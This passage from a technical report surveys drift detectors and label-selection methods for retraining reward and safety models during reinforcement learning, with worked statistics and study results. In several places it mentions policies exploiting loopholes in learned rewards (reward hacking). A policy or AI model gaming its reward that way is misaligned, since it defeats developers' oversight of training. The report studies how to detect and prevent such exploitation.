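The rule raises an alarm when Sₜ > h and then sets the sum back to zero. The allowance k is the deviation the developer is willing to ignore in each batch. Values below μ₀ + k reduce the sum, but taking the maximum with zero keeps it from going negative, so a long run of low values doesn't hide a later rise.

Engineers often set k to half a standard deviation and h to five standard deviations, which gives k = 0.0025 and h = 0.025 here. If we ignore noise, each batch at 0.030 adds 0.030 − 0.020 − 0.0025 = 0.0075 to the sum. The sum goes from 0.0075 to 0.0150, 0.0225 and then 0.0300, so it passes the limit at the fourth batch.

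Real batches are noisy, so some of them would cross the 0.035 limit by chance, and the CUSUM would sometimes raise an alarm when nothing had changed. The averages below assume that batch values are independent and normally distributed. (The CUSUM figures come from a standard approximation.)

| Rule | Batches between false alarms | Batches to detect a rise to 0.025 | Batches to detect a rise to 0.030 |
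|---|---|---|---|
| Two-sigma limit (0.030) | 44 | 6 | 2 |
| Three-sigma limit (0.035) | 740 | 44 | 6 |
| CUSUM, h = 0.020 | 340 | 8 | 3 |
| CUSUM, h = 0.025 | 940 | 10 | 4 |

With any rule, a lower threshold detects rises sooner but causes more false alarms. Lowering the control limit from three sigma to two cuts the delay for a rise to 0.030 from six batches to two, but would cause about eleven false alarms over 500 batches. The CUSUM with h = 0.025 would cause about one false alarm in every two runs of that length. For small lasting rises, it has both fewer false alarms and a shorter delay than the three-sigma limit. The three-sigma limit detects sudden large jumps sooner, catching a jump to 0.045 in the first batch while the CUSUM needs a second, so it makes sense to run both.

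The faster the policy exploits a bad score, the less delay a developer can accept. A false alarm wastes labels, tries annotators' patience, and may trigger an unnecessary retraining run. A late alarm lets the policy keep training on wrong rewards, as it did in the *Cooper* experiment. When the policy takes large steps, a lower alarm limit is probably worth the extra labels.

### Adaptive windows

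ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà published in 2007, needs no separate baseline period. It keeps a window of recent values and repeats these steps:

1. Add the newest value to the window.
2. Split the window into an older part with n₀ values and a newer part with n₁ values, and compare their averages. Try many split points.
3. If any two averages differ by more than ε, report a change and discard the older part.

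For values between 0 and 1, the bound is

ε = √( ln(4n/δ) / (2m) ), with n = n₀ + n₁ and m = n₀n₁/n.

The developer chooses δ, which limits the chance of a false alarm at each step. The window grows while nothing changes and shrinks after a change. A longer window makes the comparison more sensitive.

ADWIN's guarantee holds for any distribution, so it needs a lot of data. The variance of a set of probabilities can't exceed 0.25, so ε for disagreement shrinks to a quarter of the formula's value. With δ = 0.002 and 100,000 earlier replies averaging 0.020, ADWIN would need about 6,400 new replies averaging 0.030 to report a change, which takes seven batches of 1,000. The formula depends on the number of values but not on how much they vary, so a developer who gave it one average per batch would wait thousands of batches. Common implementations shorten the wait by using the measured variance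 to tighten the bound, but giving ADWIN individual replies is still better.

ADWIN detects decreases as well as increases. A drop in disagreement is rarely a reason to buy labels, so a relabelling trigger should fire only if the newer average is higher than the older one.

### A baseline that follows the drift

Some developers compare each value with a moving average of recent batches to avoid choosing a baseline period, but the rule then cannot detect slow change.

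Suppose disagreement rises from 0.020 by 0.0002 per batch, and the baseline is the average of the previous 20 batches. That average lags the current value by 10.5 batches, so the deviation never exceeds 10.5 × 0.0002 = 0.0021. This is below the allowance of 0.0025, so the CUSUM stays at zero. After 100 batches, disagreement has doubled to 0.040 without triggering an alarm.

With the baseline fixed at 0.020, disagreement first exceeds it by more than the allowance at batch 13. The CUSUM grows by 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.0005 and so on from that batch on, and raises an alarm at batch 28, when disagreement is 0.0256.

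The Page–Hinkley test, a variant of CUSUM, has a milder form of the same weakness. It accumulates deviations from the mean of everything observed so far, which still moves towards the new level, though more slowly than a 20-batch average. ADWIN keeps old values until it finds a difference, so a slow drift eventually causes an alarm. It then uses the newer level as its baseline, so if the developer dismisses the alarm, ADWIN won't raise another until disagreement rises again from that level.

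### When the data change at every policy update

A policy is supposed to change during reinforcement learning, and every update alters its behaviour a little. Given enough replies, a test of whether the current replies differ from the ones people labelled will therefore find a difference, and the developer learns nothing from the alarm. In a factory, by contrast, a change suggests that something has gone wrong, because the process is supposed to stay the same.

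A change in the inputs matters only if it affects the scoring model. Sethi and Kantardzic illustrate this with two classifiers trained on different views of the same data. The same shift in the inputs leaves one unaffected and makes the other fail completely, yet detectors that examine only the inputs raise the same alarm for both. Disagreement depends on the scoring model as well as the inputs, so it is a better candidate for the trigger, though it also drifts during healthy training.

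Collecting more replies makes this problem worse. If the standard deviation of 0.005 came entirely from sampling, averaging 100 times as many replies would reduce it to 0.0005, and the three-sigma limit would fall to 0.0215. The rule would then raise an alarm at 0.022, even though the model's accuracy may not have changed. A control limit tests whether a shift could be noise, and in reinforcement learning the shift soon becomes too large to be noise.

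The developer can instead choose the allowance k so that the sum ignores harmless rises in disagreement. Suppose audit labels from an earlier run showed that the scoring model was still accurate at a disagreement of 0.025 but not at 0.035. With k = 0.005, a steady disagreement of 0.025 adds nothing to the sum on average. A rise to 0.030 adds 0.005 per batch and, with h unchanged, triggers the alarm at the sixth batch instead of the fourth. A two-batch delay seems acceptable in exchange for ignoring harmless drift, but the calculation relies on those audit labels, and the relationship between disagreement and accuracy in one run may not hold in the next.

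Successive policies also resemble each other, so consecutive batch averages aren't independent. If one average is high only because the policy has briefly taken up an odd phrasing, the next few will probably be high too. A CUSUM adds these up, so false alarms are more frequent than the rate in the table. Developers can estimate the actual false-alarm rate by running the rule on logs from earlier runs in which the scoring model stayed accurate.

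### Resets, warm-up periods and cooldowns

Retraining changes the ensemble and therefore its normal level of disagreement. New labels might bring the average down to 0.012. A rise back to 0.020 would then be worth noticing, but it would not trigger a rule that still used the old baseline. If the new ensemble instead disagreed more than the old one everywhere, the old baseline would cause alarms immediately. After each retraining, the developer has to reset the accumulated sum to zero, discard the old window, and measure μ₀ and σ₀ again with the new ensemble.

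Resetting the baseline after each retraining can let disagreement rise gradually. If each retraining only partly fixes the problem, the baseline may go from 0.020 to 0.026 to 0.033, and each new baseline makes the higher level look normal. A fixed ceiling that resets don't change guards against this. A ceiling works better for disagreement on probabilities than on raw rewards, because retraining can change the scale of the rewards.

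A warm-up period is the time after a reset during which the rule collects values but can't raise an alarm. It gives the baseline enough data and lets the policy adjust to the new rewards. A cooldown is a minimum gap between requests for labels. When human contractors labelled the Atari clips, their answers could arrive more than a million steps late. Any alarm in that interval would probably concern a problem the contractors were already working on, so a cooldown at least as long as the labelling turnaround avoids paying twice for labels on the same problem. The run is less well monitored during both periods, so an alarm from the absolute ceiling should override them.

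### Monitoring uncertainty in data streams

Researchers on data streams have tested triggers far more thoroughly than researchers on reward models. They call any change that makes a model outdated "concept drift", which covers both input shift and standard shift. Their classic detectors monitor the error rate, so they need labels all the time. Sethi and Kantardzic estimate the cost of this for detecting hate speech among 500 million tweets a day. Labelling only 0.5% of them, at a dollar per 50 tweets, would cost $50,000 a day and occupy 350 people for 12 hours each, mostly to confirm that the model still works.

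In 2021 Lucas Baier and colleagues used the model's uncertainty instead of its error rate to detect drift. Their method estimates the uncertainty with dropout and monitors it with ADWIN, according to *AUTOREGRESSIVE BASED DRIFT DETECTION METHOD* (Zoubeirou A Mayaki and Riveill, 2022). The detector needs no labels until it raises an alarm.

In *An Empirical Study of Uncertainty Estimation Techniques for Detecting Drift*, Winter, Jourdan and colleagues (2023) tested this idea with five ways of measuring uncertainty on seven data streams. They trained a classifier on the first 5% of each stream and ran ADWIN on the entropy of its predictions. After every alarm, they retrained the classifier on that 5% plus the latest 1%, with true labels. They measured performance with Matthews' correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing.

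The table gives the researchers' results for the simplest method, the entropy of a single network. The last column comes from a separate experiment, in which they compared retraining when triggered with retraining the same number of times at even intervals. That experiment used SWAG, which approximates many networks by sampling weights around a trained one.

| Dataset | No retraining | With trigger | Retrainings | Trigger against even spacing |
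|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas sensors | 0.273 | 0.455 | 36 | Better |
| Electricity prices | 0.178 | 0.424 | 11 | Better |
| Rialto (time-lapse images) | 0.532 | 0.537 | 43 | Similar |
| Insects, abrupt change | 0.471 | 0.519 | 9 | Better |
| Insects, gradual change | 0.087 | 0.241 | 3 | Similar |
| Insects, gradual and abrupt | 0.304 | 0.530 | 24 | Worse |
| Insects, gradual and recurring | 0.141 | 0.253 | 18 | Worse |

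The improvement over no retraining mostly shows that fresh labels help. The comparison with evenly spaced retraining is a better test of the trigger, which won on three datasets and lost on two. That only weakly supports the claim that uncertainty is a good signal for when to retrain. On Rialto, the 43 retrainings raised the score by only 0.005, even though they could have used labels for up to 43% of the stream.

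Winter and colleagues also adjusted δ to the dataset, using four values between 0.1 and 10⁻²⁰ across the seven datasets. For the Rialto dataset they used 10⁻²⁰, which in theory should almost never produce a false alarm, yet ADWIN still triggered 43 retrainings. The changes it detected were presumably real, but retraining on them barely helped. A developer starting a new reinforcement learning run therefore has no obvious value of δ to copy.

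The choice of uncertainty method made little difference, and the ensemble took more than twice as long to run as the single network. Ensembles may still be useful for triggers, because the researchers didn't test ensemble disagreement on its own. They used the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction, which mixes label noise with model uncertainty.

### Margin density and a second model

Sethi and Kantardzic propose Margin Density Drift Detection (MD3), which monitors only the inputs in a classifier's region of uncertainty. Margin density is the share of all inputs that fall in that region. For a safety model, a developer could track the share of replies with a predicted probability of harm between, say, 0.3 and 0.7. If that share rises from its usual 4% to 9%, more of the policy's behaviour has moved to where the safety model has trouble separating safe from unsafe.

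Many irrelevant changes don't affect margin density. When a policy starts writing longer greetings and the safety model rates all of them 0.01, the inputs have shifted but the margin density has not. Sethi and Kantardzic tested MD3 on four cybersecurity datasets and six others to which they had added drift. They report far fewer false alarms than with detectors that monitor only the inputs, and performance comparable to that of a detector with every label. The drift they added may not resemble the changes that a policy produces. MD3 also can't detect new behaviour that the safety model confidently misjudges, because confident predictions lie outside the margin.

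None of these methods can detect standard shift when the inputs stay the same, as Pham, Premkumar and colleagues (2024), in *Time to Retrain?*, point out. Their method, CDSeer, adds a second model, the inspector, and keeps retraining it on a small supply of new labels. It works as follows:

1. Group the most recent inputs into clusters.
2. Ask experts to label a sample from the clusters, at most 1% of the inputs.
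3. Spread those labels to similar inputs and train the inspector on them.
4. Count how often the deployed model and the inspector give different answers, and run DDM or Page–Hinkley on that rate.

If the standard changes, the new labels reflect it and the inspector's output starts to differ from the deployed model's. On a private dataset from the telecommunications company Ericsson, the alarms were 57.1% more precise than those of the best earlier method that uses few labels, with 99% fewer labels. A small, steady supply of new labels seems necessary for a chatbot whose safety rules change from time to time. Spreading labels between similar inputs is riskier with language, because one word can make a harmless reply dangerous.

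### Relearning a reward machine

Triggers are less common inside reinforcement learning. One of the clearest comes from work on reward machines, which are small state diagrams that track an agent's progress through a task and give a reward when it advances. If the task is to fetch coffee and bring it to an office, the machine has one state for an agent without coffee, another for an agent carrying it, and a final state for success.

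*Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that learns a reward machine while the policy trains. The agent's sensors sometimes misreport events such as reaching the coffee machine, so the method keeps a probability for each state of the reward machine. At the end of an episode, the environment reveals whether the agent reached the goal, failed for good or did neither. If the reward machine gave the true outcome probability q, its error for that episode is −ln q.

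Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, extend the method and state the rule as follows:

1. Add up the errors since the last relearning and divide by the number of episodes.
2. If the warm-up period is over and this average exceeds β = 0.6, set the counters to zero and learn a new machine.
3. Keep the new machine only if it fits the recorded examples better than the old one.
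4. Start the policy again from scratch.

(The 2024 paper prints the comparison the other way round, with relearning when the average falls below β. That would replace machines that work, so anyone who implements the rule should follow the 2026 version.)

An average error of 0.6 corresponds to giving the true outcome a probability of about 0.55 each time. Suppose a machine gives the true outcome a probability of 0.95 in nine episodes out of ten and 0.01 in the other. Its average error is 0.51, which is below 0.6, so relearning doesn't start. With two such failures in ten episodes, the average rises to 0.96 and relearning starts.

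Noise alone can raise the error. With two possible outcomes, a machine that is 80% sure and right 80% of the time has an average error of 0.50, just below the threshold. If both figures are 70%, the error is 0.61, so the rule would keep triggering relearning however good the machine was. In the 2024 experiments, agents relearned more often when their sensors were noisier. In the 2026 experiments, the frequency stayed stable across noise levels, which the researchers attribute to collecting more episodes between checks.

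Because the average covers every episode since the last relearning, a long run of good episodes delays the next alarm. Suppose the error is 0.05 while the machine works and 2.0 after it stops working, and the alarm threshold is 0.6. The average passes the threshold after 40 bad episodes if 100 good ones came first, but after 393 if 1,000 did. A CUSUM with a fixed baseline avoids this delay because its sum stays near zero while the machine works.

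Late alarms could also be harmful in the 2024 experiments because the policy restarted after each one. Many agents on the coffee-and-mail task with the noisiest sensors relearned near the end of training and finished with poor policies. Retraining a scoring model doesn't usually discard the policy, but an alarm in the last few batches of a run may still leave too little training to benefit from the new model. A larger difference is that the environment in those experiments provides every episode's outcome automatically, while a chatbot developer would have to pay people to label outcomes.

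### Asking for help when progress stops

*Selective Progress-Aware Querying for Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Muraleedharan and J H, 2025) bases its trigger on the policy's progress. Its method, SPARQ, queries a person if performance has dropped by more than a set amount or hasn't improved for P steps. It does this only if some of the query budget remains and the cooldown since the last query has ended.

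The paper recommends setting P to one to two times the median episode length and the drop threshold to the 5th to 10th percentile of drop sizes early in training. The developer then adjusts the cooldown until the rate of requests matches the budget.

Muraleedharan and J H tested SPARQ on a simulated robot arm that picks up a cube. Without help, the policy succeeded 61% of the time. With SPARQ, it always succeeded and used 13.2% of the query budget, about half as much as a policy that always asked for help. But a policy that asked at random moments also always succeeded, using 12.6% of the budget. The researchers attribute this to the simplicity of the task, where help is useful at almost any time. That may be right, but the experiment still provides no evidence that the trigger picks better moments than chance.

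SPARQ also collects corrective actions and doesn't retrain a reward model. Applying its rule to a learned reward would be dangerous, because a policy that has found a loophole keeps scoring higher. The rising scores would look like progress, so the rule would trigger no requests at the time when the developer needs new labels.

### TraCeS retrains without a statistical trigger

*TraCeS* (Low and Kumar, 2025) continually retrains a safety model while a policy learns to control simulated robots. The model learns from trajectories (recorded stretches of behaviour), each with a single label for whether the whole trajectory was safe. It identifies the steps that made a trajectory unsafe by treating the probability of safety as a product of one factor per step. The further a step's factor falls below 1, the more that step reduced the probability that the trajectory was safe.

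Low and Kumar first train the model to about 95% accuracy on existing data. During reinforcement learning they then follow these steps:

1. Collect trajectories from the current policy.
2. Once there is a "sufficient number" of them, compute a measure of uncertainty for each.
3. Label the trajectories with high uncertainty.
4. Retrain the model on these labels together with old data from the first stage, so that it doesn't forget what it learned there.

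The timing of retraining depends only on how many trajectories have accumulated. The uncertainty measure is used only to choose which trajectories to label. The paper doesn't give the number of trajectories that triggers retraining or the cut-off for high uncertainty.

That measure is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. The network predicts a mean and variance for the logarithm of each step's factor. Adding these up over the trajectory gives

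CV = √(sum of variances) / |sum of means|.

Dividing by the mean can make the method label an almost certainly safe trajectory before a borderline one. Suppose one trajectory has a total log-probability of −0.7, or about a 50% chance of being safe, with a standard deviation of 0.35. Its CV is 0.5. Another has a total of −0.02, or a 98% chance of being safe, with a standard deviation of 0.02. Its CV is 1, so the method would label it first. The variance also comes from a single network's output, so *RewardUQ* would classify it as label noise.

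The method still worked well in the experiments. A script with access to the true safety rule supplied the labels, and selective labelling used about 2,600 to 8,800 trajectories per run, depending on the task. Average safety cost stayed within the limit on all twelve tasks. Labelling every trajectory gave broadly similar rewards and costs. This shows that the safety model didn't need many of the labels. However, Low and Kumar didn't compare their selection with a random one of the same size or vary the timing of retraining.

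## Selecting the cases for people to label

Once a trigger starts a round of labelling, the developer has to choose which cases to send to annotators. Suppose the policy has written 10,000 replies since the last round and the budget covers 500 labels. The trigger needed only an average over many replies, but selection needs a useful value for each one, so a statistic can be good enough for the trigger and still be a poor way to select cases. If disagreement is only loosely related to error on individual replies, ranking the replies by disagreement achieves little, even though much of the noise may cancel out in a batch average.

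Developers can combine almost any timing rule with any selection rule. TraCeS, for example, uses uncertainty to choose trajectories but not to time retraining. The method of Asghari and colleagues uses one question per prompt throughout training, so disagreement affects the choice of question but not the timing.

### Random, entropy, disagreement and novelty

Random selection gives every current reply the same chance of being labelled. It needs no extra computation, and the labels represent the policy's current behaviour. But if a new kind of mistake appears in 1% of replies, a random sample of 500 will include only about five examples of it.

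The other common rules rank the replies and label those at the top. Here are four replies with the predictions of an ensemble of five safety models:

| Reply | Predicted probability of being unsafe | Entropy of the average | Disagreement | Similar replies already labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A joke that splits annotators | 0.5 from all five | 1 bit | 0 | Many |
| Advice on combining two medicines | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 1 bit | 0.08 | A few |
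| Dangerous instructions in a rare dialect | 0.02 from all five | 0.14 bits | 0 | None |
| A soup recipe | 0.02 from all five | 0.14 bits | 0 | Many |

Highest-entropy selection ranks the joke and the medical advice equally, although another label on the joke would improve the models very little. Highest-disagreement selection picks only the medical advice. Both rules miss the dangerous instructions, which all five models get wrong with high confidence. Novelty-based selection finds them because nobody has labelled anything similar, but it would also use a label on a soup recipe in the same dialect.

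Ranking can also waste labels on near-identical replies. If the policy has just learned one new trick, the 500 replies with the most disagreement may be 500 versions of that trick. A developer can avoid this by clustering the replies, as CDSeer does, and taking a few from each cluster.

### How RLSF uses novelty

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) introduces Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), a training method that uses novelty to choose which cases to label. RLSF trains a policy on a known reward while learning a safety model from an evaluator, which can be a person or a program. The policy must keep its total safety cost below a limit.

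To decide whether a state is new, RLSF first turns it into a short code. A state s is a list of measurements, such as positions and speeds. RLSF multiplies it by a matrix A of random numbers and keeps only the signs:

φ(s) = sgn(As).

For example, suppose each state has two measurements and A has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, −1). The state (0.6, 0.2) gives the products 0.6, 0.2 and 0.4, so its code is + + +. The state (0.5, 0.3) has the same code and counts as the same state. The state (0.2, 0.6) gives 0.2, 0.6 and −0.4, so its code is + + −. Adding rows to A divides the states more finely, so more of them count as new.

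RLSF then repeats these steps:

1. Run the current policy and collect a set of trajectories.
2. Look up how often each state's code has appeared in trajectories that the evaluator has already seen. A state is novel if the count is zero.
3. If a trajectory contains at least e novel states, show it to the evaluator, who labels each segment of it unsafe if any state in the segment is unsafe.
4. Raise the counts for the states in that trajectory before checking the next one.
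5. Train the safety model on the stored labels, use it to estimate the cost of every collected trajectory, and update the policy.

(The printed algorithm has the inequality in step 2 reversed, so that a state counts as novel if its count is above zero. Since every count starts at zero, an implementation of that version would never ask anything. The definition in the paper's text is the correct one.)

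Step 4 reduces the problem of near-copies, because once the evaluator has seen one trajectory, similar ones in the same round no longer qualify. It also means that RLSF's novelty rule determines when to ask as well as what to ask, so the number of questions falls without a schedule. Early in training most trajectories reach new states, while later ones mostly repeat familiar states. If the policy then discovers a new region, the questions resume.

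The signs depend only on the direction of s, so (6, 2) gets the same code as (0.6, 0.2). A robot whose measurements had all grown tenfold would not count as being in a new state. Appending a 1 to every list of measurements before hashing would fix this.

### What the RLSF experiments show

A direct test supported the premise behind novelty selection. After 250,000 training steps, the safety model was less accurate on novel trajectories from the next 50,000 steps than on the familiar ones.

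Chirra and colleagues then compared novelty selection with four alternatives, which combined two schedules with two selection rules. They queried the evaluator on either a constant number of trajectories each round or a number that decreased in proportion to 1/t, and chose the trajectories either at random or by highest average entropy. Novelty selection used about 1,950 queries on average, and each alternative had a budget of 2,000. Entropy did better than random selection, the decreasing schedule did better than the constant one, and novelty selection did better than all four alternatives. The researchers ran a similar comparison on a second task, where novelty selection used about 3,600 queries and each alternative had a budget of 4,000.

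The policy performed better with nearly the same number of labels. Selecting by novelty changed both the trajectories and the times, so the experiment can't separate their effects. The comparison did not include ensemble disagreement, and each result averages only three runs.

A developer who uses RLSF also can't fix the number of labels in advance. Across the benchmark and driving tasks, the average number of trajectories labelled per run ranged from 647 to 7,892. The highest figure comes from a task in which the evaluator labelled each of a trajectory's 1,000 states separately, which required about 7.9 million judgements. A script with access to the true safety cost supplied every label, so the experiments involved no annotator fatigue or labelling mistakes. With human labels, the rule "ask only if the count is zero" seems too strict, because one wrong answer could permanently determine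 how the model treats a state.

RLSF would not react to a standard shift, because states stay familiar when people change their minds about them. To use the method on chatbots, a developer would have to hash a numerical representation of each reply's meaning, because nearly every long reply is new text. The result would depend heavily on how good that representation is.

### A negative result with human labels

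Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, found no benefit from selecting by disagreement. They hid people's labels for about 93,000 comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, then used each selection rule to reveal up to 4,096 of them. At each step, they drew 16 comparisons at random and used the rule to choose which one's label to reveal.

They tested random choice, highest entropy, and highest variance of the preference probability across an ensemble. They also tested Thompson sampling, which picks an ensemble member at random and takes the case that member scores highest. Over five runs with a 417-million-parameter model, none of the other rules produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice.

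The researchers then checked how well disagreement predicted error. They trained one reward model on all the human labels and treated its predicted probabilities as the truth. They trained ensembles on new labels drawn from those probabilities, so they knew the label noise exactly and could measure each ensemble's error on every comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error rose from 0.25 with three ensemble members to 0.36 with 42. Even with 42 members, disagreement explained only about 13% of the variation in error.

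Gleave and Irving suspect that their ensemble members were too similar. Each began as a copy of the same pretrained model with a new random final layer. Later work by Eisenstein and colleagues supports this suspicion. They found that reward models with different pretraining seeds disagreed more on new outputs than models that shared a seed.

The labels also limited how well any selection rule could do. A model of the same size trained on every label agreed with people on only 62% of test comparisons, and guessing would get 50%. With only 12 percentage points between the two, a moderate advantage over random selection would be hard to detect.

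### Three positive results with machine labels

Duan and colleagues started with 100,000 solutions to mathematics problems and labelled only those that failed one of the two confidence checks described earlier. With half the labels, their model reached an F1 score (a measure that combines missed errors and false alarms) of 0.673 on a test of finding the first wrong step. This matched the score from training on all 100,000 and was 3.3 percentage points higher than the score from labelling the same number of solutions chosen at random.

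They tried twelve pairs of thresholds on the same test and highlighted the best result, so the 3.3-point gain is probably somewhat too high. But most of the other pairs also beat random selection.

The researchers then applied the checks to 1,061,763 unlabelled solutions and kept 563,030 for labelling, which left 47.0% unlabelled. To test whether the kept solutions were more useful, they trained the same starting model on 256,000 of them and, separately, on 256,000 drawn from the whole pool. The model trained on the kept solutions did consistently better. The language model QwQ-32B supplied the labels, and no policy was training at the time.

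Sun, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty and Influence Aware Reward Model Refinement*, come closer to the situation in this report, because they selected from replies that a policy wrote during reinforcement learning. Their method works as follows:

1. Train a policy on the average score of an ensemble of reward models, and store its replies.
2. Keep the half with the highest ensemble disagreement.
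3. For each remaining reply, estimate how far training on it would reduce the loss on a set of validation examples. The estimate compares the direction of the two gradients. Keep the top half again, which leaves 25% of the original replies.
4. Obtain a new score from 1 to 5 for each of these replies, retrain the reward models on the scores, and train the policy further.

The researchers included step 3 because they found that many replies with high disagreement were of little use for retraining. GPT-4 gave most of the scores, after a check in which it matched human labellers on 84% to 90% of cases, depending on the score.

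A larger reward model then scored the final policies. With two-billion-parameter reward models, the average score was 0.83 for helpfulness and 0.80 for harmlessness, compared with 0.69 and 0.61 when retraining used a random 25% of replies. In a separate test that changed only the selection step, the combined rule also beat disagreement alone, gradients alone and random choice.

Sun and colleagues took the validation examples for step 3 from the test sets of the dataset they used to evaluate the policies. This weakens their result, because the gradient step may have favoured replies that helped on that particular test.

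Asghari and colleagues report the largest gain. They label the most disputed pair among 16 responses to each prompt. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their policy performed as well as one trained in the standard way on 200,000 labels.

Selection accounts for only part of this tenfold saving in labels. The standard method collected all its labels on the starting policy's responses, while the new one labelled current responses and updated both models after every batch of 64 prompts. A fairer comparison is with a version of the new method that chose two of the 16 responses at random. Selecting by disagreement still did better, but the researchers plot the gap without giving its size. They also predict a thousandfold saving at a million labels, by extrapolating from curves fitted to much smaller runs.

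### Why the results conflict

| Study | Cases to choose from | Source of the labels | Result against random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Stored pairs of summaries | People | No significant gain |
| Duan and colleagues | Stored mathematics solutions | A language model | 3.3 points better at half the labels |
| Sun and colleagues | Replies from the policy's training | Mostly GPT-4 | Better, when combined with gradients |
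| Asghari and colleagues | Pairs from 16 current responses | A simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better |

The only study that used human labels was also the only one that found no gain. This may be a coincidence, but label noise is a plausible explanation. A single model usually gives a difficult case a stable label that another network can learn, but when many people do the labeling, the difficult cases include some on which they disagree, and the amount of noise varies a lot from case to case. In theory, variance across an ensemble should not reflect that noise, but a poor ensemble may not separate it from the model's own uncertainty. The simulator used by Asghari and colleagues adds chance by drawing each choice at random from a predicted probability, but it still represents one consistent set of preferences.

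The similarity of the ensemble members can't be the whole explanation, because all three positive studies also built their ensembles on a single pretrained model. But two of them took the steps described earlier to keep the members different from one another, which may be why the members' disagreement was more useful.

Some rules also had more candidates to choose from than others. Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs, many of them nearly identical, so a good rule can avoid many pointless questions. Half of the mathematics solutions were easy enough to skip. Gleave and Irving could choose only among existing pairs and acknowledge that this may understate the benefit of selection. They also note that an earlier ensemble method, by Christiano and colleagues in 2017, improved label efficiency in about three quarters of the robotics and Atari tasks tested, so results were mixed even before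 anyone tried language models.

Finally, the studies measured success differently. Asghari and colleagues used the same simulator to label responses and to judge the final policy, so a rule that led to faster learning of the simulator's quirks would have scored better. Gleave and Irving tested against human judgements.

Developers therefore shouldn't assume that labelling cases with high disagreement will work better than labelling random ones. They can test this at little cost by splitting one round's labels evenly between random and high-disagreement cases, training a scoring model on each half, and comparing the two models on a separate random sample of current behaviour. If the models perform equally well, random selection is the better choice because it has fewer side effects.

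### Labelling unsafe behaviour before it happens

The rules so far choose among things the policy has already done. A robot would have to drive off a cliff before anyone could label the fall as unsafe. (Chatbots have less of a problem here, since a dangerous reply that only an annotator reads does little harm.)

Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, propose asking about imaginary trajectories instead. Their method, ReQueST, has four steps:

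1. Collect trajectories from the environment and train a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action.
2. Use the dynamics model to construct a trajectory τ that maximises J(τ) + λ log p(τ). Here J measures how useful a label on the trajectory would be, p(τ) measures how realistic the trajectory is, and λ sets the balance between them.
3. Ask a person to mark each step as good, unsafe or neutral, and retrain an ensemble of reward models on the answers.
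4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the person is satisfied with the reward models, and only then let a policy act on them.

ReQueST constructs one trajectory for each of four versions of J:

- **High disagreement** across the ensemble, where a label is likely to change the predictions.
- **High predicted reward**, which brings up loopholes that a policy would otherwise find later.
- **Low predicted reward**, which adds examples of unsafe behaviour that rarely occur in ordinary data.
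- **Distance from labelled trajectories**, which is a form of novelty.

The most valuable addition to the rules above is to select cases with high predicted reward. This catches cases where every ensemble member gives the same undeserved high score, which selecting by disagreement would miss. An annotator can then correct the mistake before the policy learns to exploit it.

The researchers tested ReQueST on a simple navigation task with a trap in one corner. During training the agent started in the opposite corner and almost never came near the trap, but in the final test it started close by. Methods that collected labels only for real trajectories produced reward models that recognised none of the unsafe states, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST's reward model recognised all of them, and its agent never entered the trap. The task strongly favours ReQueST, because the other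 methods can get labels for the trap only if the agent goes there during training. The labels also came from a program instead of a person.

Imaginary trajectories can become too strange for people to judge. In the navigation task, ReQueST worked only when its trajectories could include states the agent could not have reached from its starting point. In a car-racing game, it did best when every trajectory had to be possible under the dynamics model. Reddy and colleagues recommend using realistic trajectories when training and use take place under similar conditions, and allowing less realistic ones when they don't.

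Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) tried the method with human data in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments Using Human Feedback*. The agent's task was to collect apples in a three-dimensional arena. One version of the arena had no walls, so the agent could fall off. Contractors spent 160 hours exploring the arena to provide data for the dynamics model. They then spent 10 hours watching imagined clips and drawing a curve for each one to rate every moment. The first 500 clips came from random actions, and the next 200 came from searches for very high or very low predicted reward.

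In the arena without walls, training caused 3 to 20 times fewer falls than standard reinforcement learning, and the final agent collected two of the three apples on average. Contractors' mistakes while exploring caused most of the remaining falls. When Rahtz and colleagues removed the trajectories with falls and repeated the whole procedure, the final agent was about as safe as before. This suggests that the dynamics model needs no examples of disasters, at least for a danger as visible as a cliff edge.

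The dynamics model is therefore the most time-consuming part of ReQueST. It took sixteen times as many hours as the labelling, although a developer can reuse one model for many tasks. Collecting data for the model may also be unsafe, because Reddy and colleagues used random exploration, which can enter dangerous states.

### The bias in selected labels

Replies chosen for high disagreement are not a representative sample of the policy's output. Suppose 1,000 of the 10,000 replies have high disagreement and the safety model is wrong on 30% of them, while it is wrong on 2% of the other 9,000. It makes 300 + 180 = 480 mistakes, so its true error rate is 4.8%. A developer who labels 500 of the high-disagreement replies will measure an error rate of about 30% and find none of the 180 mistakes in the other group, which are more than a third of the total. If those 180 mistakes doubled during the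 next stretch of training, the measured error rate would not change.

Selection also affects training because it creates its own input shift. If 40% of the selected replies are unsafe but only 3% of all replies are, a model trained mostly on labels for the selected replies may overestimate the probability that ordinary replies are harmful.

Statistical weights can correct both problems if every reply has some chance of selection. Let πᵢ be the probability that reply i receives a label, and let eᵢ be 1 if the model is wrong about it and 0 otherwise. For N replies, an unbiased estimate of the error rate is

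(1/N) Σ eᵢ/πᵢ, summed over the labelled replies.

Suppose the developer labels 400 random replies from the high-disagreement group and 100 from the rest. The selection probabilities are 0.4 and 1/90, so each mistake found counts as 2.5 mistakes in the first group and as 90 in the second. On average, the developer finds 120 mistakes in the first group and 2 in the second, and the estimated mistake rate is (120 × 2.5 + 2 × 90)/10,000 = 4.8%. The developer can use the same weights, 1/πᵢ, in the training loss.

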